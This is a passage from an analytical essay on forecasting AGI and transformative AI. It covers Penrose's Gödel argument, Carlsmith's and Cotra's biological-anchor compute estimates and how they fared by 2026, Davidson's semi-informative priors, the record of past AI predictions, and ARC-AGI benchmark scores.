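Roger Penrose's argument, mentioned earlier and set out in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), is about what computers can do at all, however much time they have. It begins with a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that, given any consistent set of formal rules that a computer could apply and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, one can construct a true statement about numbers that the rules can't prove.

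Suppose mathematicians' power to recognise mathematical truth is just a set of rules of this kind. Penrose argues that if the mathematicians knew the rules and trusted them, they could follow Gödel's construction and see that the unprovable statement is true. They would then know something the rules can't establish, so the rules didn't capture their ability. He concludes that mathematical insight isn't computation. He suggests that it depends on undiscovered physics that no computer can simulate. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this physics operates in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells.

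The usual objection is that the Gödel statement is true only if the mathematicians' own rules are consistent, and they can't be sure of that, because people make mistakes and sometimes hold contradictory beliefs. A computer can also work out that the statement is true if its rules are consistent, and that may be all a human knows. The physics is also doubtful. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the warm, wet brain would destroy the necessary quantum states within about 10^-13 seconds, far too soon for them to affect a neuron. Hameroff and his colleagues dispute the assumptions behind that figure.

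Even if Penrose is right, his argument rules out only ordinary computers. A machine could still use the same special physics as the brain, though people would have to discover that physics first, which could take a very long time.

It also matters how much ability the special physics is supposed to explain. Gödel's theorem shows that a fixed set of rules must miss some truths. Most mathematicians spend their careers on problems unrelated to Gödel's statements, and engineers and doctors need them even less. A computer could miss every one of them and still do almost any job that people do by thinking. If the target is a job of that kind, Penrose's argument is at most a reason for some doubt about ordinary computers, and for most targets it is a weak one.

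### An argument from architecture

*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) argues that AGI can't emerge from current neural networks "regardless of scale". The argument is conceptual and draws on philosophy, neuroscience and learning theory rather than on a single theorem. Bui describes a neural network as a "sophisticated sponge" that absorbs a relation between inputs and outputs and can behave in complicated ways. In Bui's view, it lacks the internal structure that intelligence needs, and in particular it can't reorganise itself while it works.

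Optimists sometimes cite the *universal approximation theorem*, which states, roughly, that a large enough network can match any continuous function as closely as anyone likes over a limited range of inputs. Bui objects that this addresses the wrong level of abstraction. The point is fair, since the theorem leaves out a lot that an engineer needs to know. It shows that suitable connection strengths exist, but not that training will find them or that a fixed function from inputs to outputs is the right description of a mind.

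But the claim concerns current networks, and Bui outlines what a genuinely intelligent machine would need. Bui is therefore arguing against one route while thinking another may work. If current networks lack the ability to reorganise, engineers could try to add it. They can already retrain a network on new experience, or connect it to a memory that it reads and changes as it works. It is unclear whether such additions would satisfy Bui, and a list of tasks that a network without the missing structure must fail would help.

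Brains are also networks of neurons, so the argument has to depend on how they differ from artificial ones. Brains change their own connections throughout life, unlike a model whose connection strengths stay fixed while people use it. Showing that this difference matters for a given task still takes evidence. Patients with severe amnesia can hold a sensible conversation and reason about what is in front of them, even though they form hardly any lasting memories of new events.

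Bui's standard is "genuine understanding", which the assessor's target may not require. If the target is to diagnose illnesses as accurately as a good doctor, a network that does so has met it, whether or not it understands medicine. Someone who thinks accurate diagnosis requires understanding can turn that belief into a prediction by naming the kind of patient the network will always misdiagnose. Doctors could then test the network on those patients.

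## Estimating the resources needed from the natural system

If nothing rules a capability out, the assessor needs to know what resources it would need. The natural example can help because people can often measure what a living system uses long before they can explain how it works. For example, physiologists measured the brain's power use, 20 watts, without knowing how it thinks. A *biological anchor* is a quantity that people measure or estimate in living things and use to guess what an artificial system would need.

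If engineers can do as well as nature, the amount of a resource that a natural system uses to achieve the capability is an upper bound on what they will need. A different method may need less. For example, by a rough calculation, an efficient ammonia factory uses less energy per tonne than the bacterial enzyme does.

Often, though, engineers can't do as well as nature. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) cites a brief comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who found that human technologies tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. An assessor who expects a similar shortfall should multiply the natural figure by that factor before treating the result as an upper bound.

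Even then, the bound can fail if the measurement leaves out some of the resources that went into producing the capability. An adult brain runs on twenty watts, but that figure doesn't include the resources used to grow, educate or evolve it. The capability may also have arisen by luck, a possibility the selection effect leaves open. The bound covers only the measured resource, so a machine that uses no more energy than a brain may still be far too slow.

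### Four ways to estimate the brain's computation

The best-developed anchors are for computation. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOP/s is the number per second. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any task the brain can do, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four estimation methods.

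The *mechanistic method* counts the brain's parts and estimates the computation needed to model them. A human brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and on average a signal crosses each one between 0.1 and 1 times a second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The *functional method* starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, at least roughly. The assessor finds out how much computation the computer needs for that job, then scales that figure up to the whole brain. Carlsmith does this with the retina and with the visual cortex.

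The *limit method* uses Landauer's principle from physics, according to which erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature this is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain using 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If simulating the brain takes no more than one FLOP per erasure, 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that the true requirement is higher, but he doesn't consider the method conclusive. For example, a process that erases only one bit might take many FLOP to simulate.

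The *communication method* compares how fast brains and computers move information. The research group AI Impacts treated each signal that crosses a synapse as one step along a link in a network. Computer scientists rate supercomputers by how many such steps they can take per second. A supercomputer with the brain's score could typically do about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith discusses this method only briefly and says he hasn't vetted the estimates.

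| Method | Starting point | Estimate in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals crossing synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional, retina | Programs that do some of the retina's work | 10^12 to 10^20 |
| Functional, visual cortex | Programs that label photographs | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | The brain's energy use | at most about 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | Movement of signals between neurons | about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

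### Why the estimates differ so much

The retina alone accounts for a spread of eight orders of magnitude, much of it from disagreement about what the retina does. Moravec treated it as a detector of edges and movement. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and he allowed each of them ten detections a second at 100 calculations per detection, for a total of 10^9 calculations a second. Two more recent neural networks predict the individual pulses that the retina's output cells send to the brain. Carlsmith roughly estimates that they would need 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s if scaled up to a whole retina. He suspects that this is more than the retina's job requires, although Moravec's figure leaves out some of what the retina does.

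Scaling from the retina to the brain adds more uncertainty. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses, and nobody knows which ratio to use. The resulting estimates range from 10^12 (the lowest retina figure times the smallest ratio) to 10^20 (the highest figure times the largest ratio).

For the visual cortex, Carlsmith uses EfficientNet-B2, a network that labels photographs about as accurately as people do on a standard test. It needs about 10^9 FLOP per photograph, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images a second, the rate at which people can recognise them. In his middle case he multiplies this by 100, because people cope better with unfamiliar pictures. He then supposes that labelling uses 1 per cent of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the whole brain's. Dividing by the whole-brain fraction gives 10^15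 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain. He admits that these fractions are "very made-up", and compares the exercise to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

The mechanistic method has a different weakness, which Carlsmith shows by applying it to a computer chip. Nvidia's V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip's actual capacity is about 10^14 FLOP/s, so this estimate is about 200,000 times too high. Counting synapses could overestimate the computation needed to match the brain in the same way, especially if the brain uses many unreliable neurons to represent a quantity that a computer could store as a single number. It could also underestimate it if some of the important work happens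 in parts that nobody has counted.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that they require more than 10^21. A task the brain does badly can require very little computation. Multiplying two long numbers in your head takes a huge number of nerve signals, but a computer needs only one FLOP.

By his central estimate, the hardware already existed in 2020. A V100 cost about $10,000, so ten would have supplied 10^15 FLOP/s for about $100,000, though they would also have needed enough memory and fast enough connections. But nobody had the software to turn them into a thinking machine. Knowing when hardware will match the brain is therefore not enough to predict when a thinking machine will arrive. The assessor also has to estimate the resources needed to find the software.

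### The cost of training

Training a neural network can produce software that nobody knows how to write, but it takes far more computation than running the finished network. Carlsmith mentions an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train.

Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, used his work to estimate the training cost of transformative AI. For most of her anchors she uses this formula:

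training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

*F* is the computation the network does per second of its own experience. Cotra starts from 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and raises it to 10^16 to allow for the inefficiency of 2020 designs. *P* is the number of *parameters*, the connection strengths that training adjusts. She estimates about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. *K* × *P*^α is the number of training examples, with *K* and α estimated from existing networks. Her central value for α is 0.8, so a network with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples.

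*H*, the *effective horizon length*, is how many seconds of experience the network needs before it gets one useful piece of feedback. A prediction of the next word can be checked at once, but a program learning to master a new profession might have to practise for years before anyone could tell how well it had done. Cotra called *H* her biggest source of uncertainty and made three versions of the estimate, with typical horizons of about 32 seconds, nine hours and a year. The median estimates are about 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 10^38 FLOP, respectively.

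The *genome anchor* keeps the long horizon but cuts the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. Evolution searched among compact genomes that produce large brains, and perhaps engineers could do something similar. The median falls to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Cotra doubts that people could design such a compact system quickly. A mouse's genome is about as large as ours, and she calculates that if the anchor were right, a fairly small network that could learn a new video game within an hour should have cost only about $2 million to train. Researchers had tried to build fast learners but had built nothing comparable.

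### One brain for one lifetime

The simplest proposal is to base the estimate on one human brain learning for one lifetime. A brain doing 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, about 32 years, does 10^24 FLOP. That is ten times the computation DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*. Training AlphaStar cost about $1 million, so if 10^24 FLOP were enough for transformative AI, it would have cost about $10 million in 2020.

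Cotra expected training to take more computation than this, because AI systems need so much experience. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 10,000. A machine would also have to acquire whatever babies already know at birth. She therefore put the median at about 1,000 times the raw figure, or 10^27 FLOP. She then lowered the probability of amounts that companies could already afford, since somebody would probably have trained a transformative system by then if so little computation were enough. This raised the median to about 10^28.

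GPT-4, released in 2023, has since provided a partial test of the raw figure of 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that training it took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 20 lifetimes of brain computation. GPT-4 did not transform the world, so 10^24 FLOP was evidently not enough with the methods of the time. But this doesn't show that 10^24 FLOP is too low for a machine that learns as efficiently as a child.

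The lifetime figure is unreliable as an upper bound mainly because it counts the child's own learning but leaves out evolution's search for a brain that learns quickly. If engineers can't find an equally good design with few resources, they may have to carry out much of that search as well.

### Every brain since the first neurons

The *evolution anchor* includes the whole search. Cotra puts the first animals with neurons at about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10^16 seconds. For most of that time, she assumes, the typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does about 10^4 FLOP/s. With 10^21 such creatures alive at a time, the total is:

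10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP

Summaries sometimes give a different number for this anchor. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review of the forecast, gives 10^45, but Cotra's report gives 10^41.

Cotra thinks evolution was a wasteful search. Its populations were much larger than a well-planned search would need, and survival often depended on luck. At 10^25 FLOP/s, evolution did as much computation in a hundredth of a second as DeepMind used to train AlphaStar. In that time evolution would have produced only early jellyfish-like animals, whose abilities are far less impressive than AlphaStar's. She therefore gave a 90 per cent chance that about 10^41 FLOP would be enough with 2020 methods, if engineers also had the data and training environments they needed.

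That last condition could invalidate the bound. The anchor counts the computation inside animals' heads, but not the soil, water, weather, food and predators around them. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects to using it as an upper bound for this reason, since simulating a realistic world takes much more computation than supplying stored text or running a simple video game. A worm's brain needs only 10^4 FLOP/s, and simulating the mud it crawls through could easily take more. If the surroundings take 1,000 times as much computation as the brains, the total rises to about 10^44 FLOP. Engineers may not need to simulate the surroundings so realistically, but nobody knows how much of the ancient world they could leave out.

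### From six anchors to a date

Cotra gave each anchor a weight, which was her probability that it came closest to the minimum needed with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
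| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | not estimated | 10% |

She acknowledges that the weights depend on intuitions that differ from person to person. The three anchors with the lowest estimates have a combined weight of 35 per cent, and the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 65, so the median is close to the medium-horizon figure.

To get a date, Cotra estimated when somebody would be able and willing to pay for the computation needed. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double roughly every two years until it approached 1 per cent of a large country's GDP.

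Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the results as a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. Strictly, these are dates by which the training run becomes affordable. In AXRP's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra treated affordability as a proxy for the arrival date, which could be later if data were scarce, for example, or earlier if someone found a cheaper method. She thought such effects roughly cancelled out, and gave 2050 as her median.

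### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, objected that the computation nature uses is a poor guide to what a different design will need. Bird muscle was a rough guide to the engine an aeroplane needed because both have to push enough air down to hold up a weight, but no known law connects the number of signals in a brain with the number of FLOP in a program that does the same job. Yudkowsky also expected somebody to discover a new way of building AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. He thought people would be looking for one long before the 2050s, so his forecast was earlier than Cotra's. He once offered an even bet on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

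Vanessa Kosoy, an AI researcher, made the objection more precise in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. She accepted that an anchor could be an upper bound if people can find algorithms as good as the brain's. But she saw no reason to think that a brain-sized network trained with current methods would perform like a brain. This is a serious difficulty for the three anchors that assume such a network, which together have 65 per cent of the weight, because a brain's worth of computation may achieve very little if the software is bad.

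Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. But in the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he wrote that he still thought the method was useful for setting limits on when transformative AI will arrive. A person who is sure it won't arrive this century has to explain why even as much computation as evolution used would not be enough, or why nobody will be able to afford the computation needed.

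This is a good defence of the evolution anchor, if the computation needed to simulate the environment doesn't undermine it. It is a weaker defence of the 2052 date, which is the median of a weighted mixture of six estimates and so isn't a bound. Readers who quoted 2052 as the expected date were using the anchors to pinpoint a date rather than to bound it, and Cotra's headline probabilities encouraged this.

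### What had happened by 2026

Most forecasters now expect AI of this kind well before 2052. Scott Alexander's 2026 review in Astral Codex Ten explains why the forecast was too late. He draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who used Epoch's data to check Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Alexander applies most of the criticisms to Cotra's version as well.

The important quantity is *effective computation*, the computation in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7.

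| Yearly growth | Expected | Found by Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | about 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective computation | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The 2.8 is the total growth Cotra and Davidson expected, 3.6, divided by the growth in efficiency they expected. The actual growth in physical computation alone was also 3.6, by coincidence. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of their error came from algorithms.

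Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score on an image-labelling test had halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.7 each year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could work directly on a well-defined test but not on a system that didn't exist yet. This was reasonable, but progress on the most advanced systems turned out to be faster than on the image test. Astral Codex Ten suggests that researchers had already made most of the easy gains on that test, while harder tasks still had plenty of room for improvement.

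The chess program experiments that Paul Christiano described in the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay show how much the choice of task matters. With modern software, someone could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about one-fiftieth of the winner's computation. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than 1,000, so hardware seems to have mattered more for that task. But software seems to matter much more for playing at the standard of 2015, because the old programs could hardly reach it on any computer.

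### Twelve orders of magnitude

GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and the middle of Cotra's distribution was nearly twelve orders of magnitude higher. If effective computation grows by a factor of *g* each year, increasing it by twelve orders of magnitude takes 12 ÷ log₁₀ *g* years.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Davidson's figures | 3.6 times | 22 |
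| Correct physical computation only | 4.7 times | 18 |
| Correct algorithmic progress only | 8.3 times | 13 |
| Correct both | 10.7 times | 12 |

Starting from 2020, these growth rates give dates between 2032 and 2042. Cotra's median was later than 2042 because she expected growth to slow as spending approached what a large economy could afford. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030 for AGI.

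A tenfold mistake in the anchor would move the date by only 1.8 years at the expected growth rate, and by just under a year at the actual one. The mistake in the growth rate moved it by ten years, because that error compounds every year.

The choice of horizon matters more on this scale, however, than Astral Codex Ten suggests. The short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is nearly 13 years of growth at 3.6 times a year. The choice made little difference to the final date because the medium horizon was near the middle of the mixture. An assessor sure of the long horizon would have forecast a much later date.

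Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and most of her report is about the anchors. The blogger nostalgebraist complained soon afterwards that she had "spent time on the wrong things". He was mainly worried about the assumption that computer hardware would keep improving, which turned out not to be the problem, but he also mentioned algorithmic progress as a weak point. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that the model used single values for quantities such as algorithmic progress instead of ranges that could change over time, which made the model look more certain than it was.

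An assessor can find such weak points in advance by changing one input at a time from its lowest plausible value to its highest and recording how far the date moves. The input that moves it most deserves the most research, even if it is dull. Here, varying algorithmic progress from 1.3 to 3.0 times a year moves the date by nine years, with the other inputs held at the values Cotra and Davidson expected.

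Using more forecasters wouldn't necessarily have fixed the problem. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes the results of running Cotra's model with figures from participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament. The model gave a 46 per cent chance that the training run would be affordable by 2050 with Cotra's own inputs, and about 20 per cent with the tournament's median inputs. The participants expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but their other inputs more than offset this and moved the forecast further from the dates that most forecasters now expect.

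### Whether the anchors were right

Correcting the growth rate gives a forecast close to current ones, but that doesn't show the anchors were correct. Current forecasts could be wrong too. Astral Codex Ten says a mixture of rough guesses may have worked as Cotra intended, or she may just have been lucky, and concludes it is "still hard to tell".

The same review argues that one anchor, which assumed a horizon of seconds would be enough, has already failed, because models can do tasks that take skilled people hours and still haven't transformed the world. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In May 2026, its estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours.

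METR measures how long a task the finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon, *H*, is how much experience the model needs for each piece of feedback in training. She allowed that skills learned from very short examples might carry over to long tasks. Some models trained mostly on next-word prediction can now do hours of programming work. This is some evidence for her short-horizon anchor, although developers also train models on longer tasks.

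Even the arrival of transformative AI might not settle which anchor was closest. Cotra's figures are for 2020 methods, so anyone who trains such a system later will have to convert the compute they used into its 2020 equivalent. For a system trained in 2032, twelve years of algorithmic progress at 3.0 times a year would make each FLOP equivalent to about 530,000 in 2020, while progress at 1.3 times a year would make it equivalent to only about 23. Depending on which rate applied to the abilities that mattered, the same training run could support anchors more than four orders of magnitude apart.

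## Setting a probability and revising it as results come in

After listing the routes and estimating the resources, an assessor still has to set a probability. It helps to start with an estimate that uses no theory of the natural mechanism, then adjust it for the other evidence. The simplest basis for that first estimate is how long people have been trying without success.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed the *rule of succession* for problems like this. If the sun has risen on *N* days in a row and you know nothing else about it, the rule gives a chance of (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2) that it will rise tomorrow. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried the rule on AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI research began as a field in 1956, so by 2020 it had gone 64 years without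 producing AGI. The rule then gives a 1/66 chance that AGI will be developed in the next year and a 20 per cent chance that it will be developed by 2036.

But in 1956 the same rule would have given AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the first year and a 91 per cent chance of arriving in the first ten. Ambitious research almost never succeeds that fast. Because the rule's initial estimate is much too high, its estimate is still too high after 64 failures.

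### Davidson's formula

Davidson replaces the 50 per cent with a first-year chance, *p*, that the assessor chooses by looking at comparable projects. He calls the result a *semi-informative prior*. After *n* years without success, the chance of success in the next year is:

1/(*n* + 1/*p*)

With *p* = 1/300 and *n* = 64, this is 1/(64 + 300) = 1/364, or about 0.27 per cent. To get the chance over sixteen years, multiply the chances of failing in each one:

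363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 = 0.958

That leaves a chance of about 4.2 per cent that somebody builds AGI in that time.

In this example, 64 years of failure lowered the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Someone who had started at 1/50 would have fallen to 1/114, less than half of that. A long record of failure therefore lowers the estimate much more for people who expected quick success. Davidson concludes that failure so far can't justify a very low estimate. Anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at around 1 per cent must have thought from the start that it would probably take many centuries.

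### Choosing the first-year chance

The answer depends mostly on *p*, the first-year chance. With everything else fixed, a *p* of 1/50 gives 12 per cent by 2036, 1/100 gives 8.9 per cent and 1/1000 gives 1.5 per cent. Davidson used four kinds of comparison to look for a reasonable value.

| Comparison | Evidence | First-year chance it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious aims of established research fields | Eleven past successes took a median of 75 years | 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one |
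| Technologies that transformed work and society | History has very few, perhaps two | below 1/130 |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians settle about 1 in 170 of the open ones each year | about 1/170 |
| Other technologies that researchers hoped to build in 2020 | The forecasts for all of them have to add up to a believable total | below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 |

He considers all four arguments fairly weak and thinks the research fields are the most relevant comparison. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess.

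One reader of the explainer *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* called the method "useless" because a "first trial" isn't clearly defined and has no sensible probability. Davidson can partly answer this because he chooses *p* by considering the chance of success over a longer period. For example, a *p* of 1/300 gives a 25 per cent chance of success within a century. Counting months instead of years then changes *p* but hardly changes the forecast. He has no similar answer to someone who thinks 25 per cent is wrong for a century, and he says that other people could reasonably differ from him by a factor of three or more.

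A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggests testing the method on other technologies with similar histories, such as mind reading or medicine that extends life faster than people age, since it should work for them too if it works for AGI. If ten such projects start together, the formula predicts about 0.3 successes in the first ten years with *p* = 1/300 and 1.7 with *p* = 1/50. Davidson expects fewer than 0.5 transformative technologies a decade, so 1/50 looks too high unless AGI is much easier than the others.

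### The start date and the unit of effort

The start date is also a judgement, but it affects the estimate less than critics might expect. With *p* = 1/300, the probability of success by 2036 is 4.8 per cent if we count from 2000, when Davidson estimates that a brain's worth of computation first became affordable. It is 2.3 per cent if we count from about 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols. The start date matters much more when *p* is high, because each extra year of failure then lowers the estimate by more.

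The estimate depends more on what counts as an attempt. A year of work by ten people isn't equivalent to a year of work by ten thousand. Davidson therefore also tried counting each 1 per cent increase in the total amount of AI research as an attempt and, separately, each 1 per cent increase in the computation used for the largest training run. Both had been growing quickly, so many more attempts would fit into the sixteen years. His central estimate rose from 4 per cent with calendar years to 8 per cent with research and 15 per cent with computation. Part of the last increase came from allowing a later start date.

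Averaging over these versions, Davidson gave AGI an 8 per cent chance by 2036, though plausible inputs gave anything from 1 to 18 per cent. The version based on computation needs a forecast of spending, and his is already out of date. In his cautious case, he assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 had cost more than that.

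The natural example affects a different input, the probability that the capability is impossible. Davidson puts this at 10 per cent for AGI in his central case, partly because human beings are already generally intelligent. The figure should be much higher for the philosopher's stone. But the effect on a near-term forecast is modest. Even with a 20 per cent chance that AGI is impossible, the simple estimate for 2036 only falls from 4.2 to 3.2 per cent. Even with a natural example, the assessor still has to estimate how long success will take.

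### The trouble with famous mistakes

People often argue from past cases instead, usually ones where an expert called something impossible and somebody then did it. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected many of these in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In one, the chemist A. W. Bickerton argued in 1926 that shooting a projectile to the Moon was basically impossible. He calculated that escaping the Earth takes about 15,000 calories per gram, while a gram of nitroglycerine contains less than 1,500, so the explosive couldn't carry even its own weight away from the Earth.

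Bickerton's figures were about right, but he wrongly assumed that all the explosive has to make the journey. A rocket burns most of its fuel early and leaves the exhaust behind, so many grams of fuel can supply the energy for each gram that escapes.

Clarke concluded from such cases that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is impossible, "he is very probably wrong". His examples don't justify "very probably", because he picked cases in which the scientist was wrong. If experts called a hundred things impossible, an author could fill a book with ten that later happened, whether ten or ninety of them had happened in total.

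The collection leaves out the physicists who dismissed perpetual-motion machines and were right. It also leaves out confident promises that failed, which are easy to forget because they produced no working invention. Alchemists, for example, spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. Davidson's list of eleven successful research projects has the same bias, which he tries to allow for in his cautious estimate.

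Clarke's examples are still useful for studying how experts go wrong. Bickerton, like Le Conte on flying machines, mistook a limit on one method for a limit on all of them. But measuring how often experts go wrong requires choosing the predictions without looking at the results. Davidson suggests listing what people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century and checking how his method would have done. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Kokotajlo wanted a study of attempts to build things with an obvious biological counterpart, which would be even more relevant. It would need to include the failures and, ideally, the projects that people gave up before anyone had heard of them.

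### What happened to predictions about AI

The sample for AI is better. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, used a database of 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, which two researchers had assembled by searching the online literature. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI.

The predicted dates for AI were little better than random guesses. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else. More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose date was still to come.

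Armstrong and colleagues think this is what we should expect. Research on expert judgement shows that experts do well when they repeat similar tasks and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone forecasting the arrival of AGI gets neither advantage. These results are a good reason to distrust dates that rest on an expert's feel for the subject, but they don't show whether the true date is early or late.

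They also examined five well-known predictions in detail. In one, the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference proposed that ten people working for two months could make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. The prediction had the usual signs of being reliable, since the organisers included some of the best-qualified people in the world and their plan was careful and divided into parts, but it was badly wrong.

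In a 1965 paper, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, compared artificial intelligence research to alchemy. He correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, and he saw why computers would struggle with ambiguous language. But he wrongly suggested that digital computers might be near their limit. A sensible reader in 1965 would have trusted the computer scientists over Dreyfus, and would have been wrong about the next twenty years but right to doubt his claim about the limits of computers.

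In 1999 Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, made many predictions about 2009. Nine volunteers assessed them as 172 separate statements, and 42 per cent of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". Armstrong and colleagues find this impressive because many of the statements were quite specific. An assessment that Kurzweil commissioned had found 102 out of 108 correct. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that his model, which extrapolated from the steady improvement of computers, deserves more trust than his judgement.

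Five famous predictions are also a selected sample, so they don't show whether optimists or sceptics are usually right. But when a forecast is divided into parts, like the estimates of computation in the previous section, we can still see which part to correct even if the forecast is wrong by decades.

### How far to move from the starting estimate

Davidson deliberately excluded evidence about how well AI systems work when he estimated an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. Someone who starts from his estimate and now puts the chance at 50 per cent has moved from odds of 8:92 to even odds. By Bayes' rule, that requires evidence about 11.5 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. Several years of strong results might add up to that, but a single impressive demonstration rarely will.

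The estimate also changes as time passes, mostly because the deadline gets closer. If 2025 ends without AGI, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2 to 2.9 per cent in the simple version with *p* = 1/300. Nearly all of this fall comes from having eleven years left instead of sixteen, rather than from the five additional years of failed effort. A year or two without success is therefore no reason to become pessimistic about a project that nobody expected to finish quickly.

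If a system reaches some level of ability, that is again an existence proof, and it refutes the claim that the system's route could never reach that level. But it doesn't show that the same route will reach the whole target, which may include abilities that the test didn't measure.

### The ARC-AGI scores

The ARC-AGI tests show how quickly a result can overturn a claim about one route. François Chollet, an AI researcher, and his colleagues chose the tests' puzzles to be easy for people and hard for machines. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores on the original version stayed below 20 per cent for five years, until 2024. Leading models had single-digit scores on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, when it came out in March 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 per cent on the original and 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's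 Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces static puzzles with small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. A few months before its release, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) predicted that success would require "new AI capabilities", including exploration, planning and memory. The scores below come from tests in which models had no help designed by their developers.

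| Date | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best model at release | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

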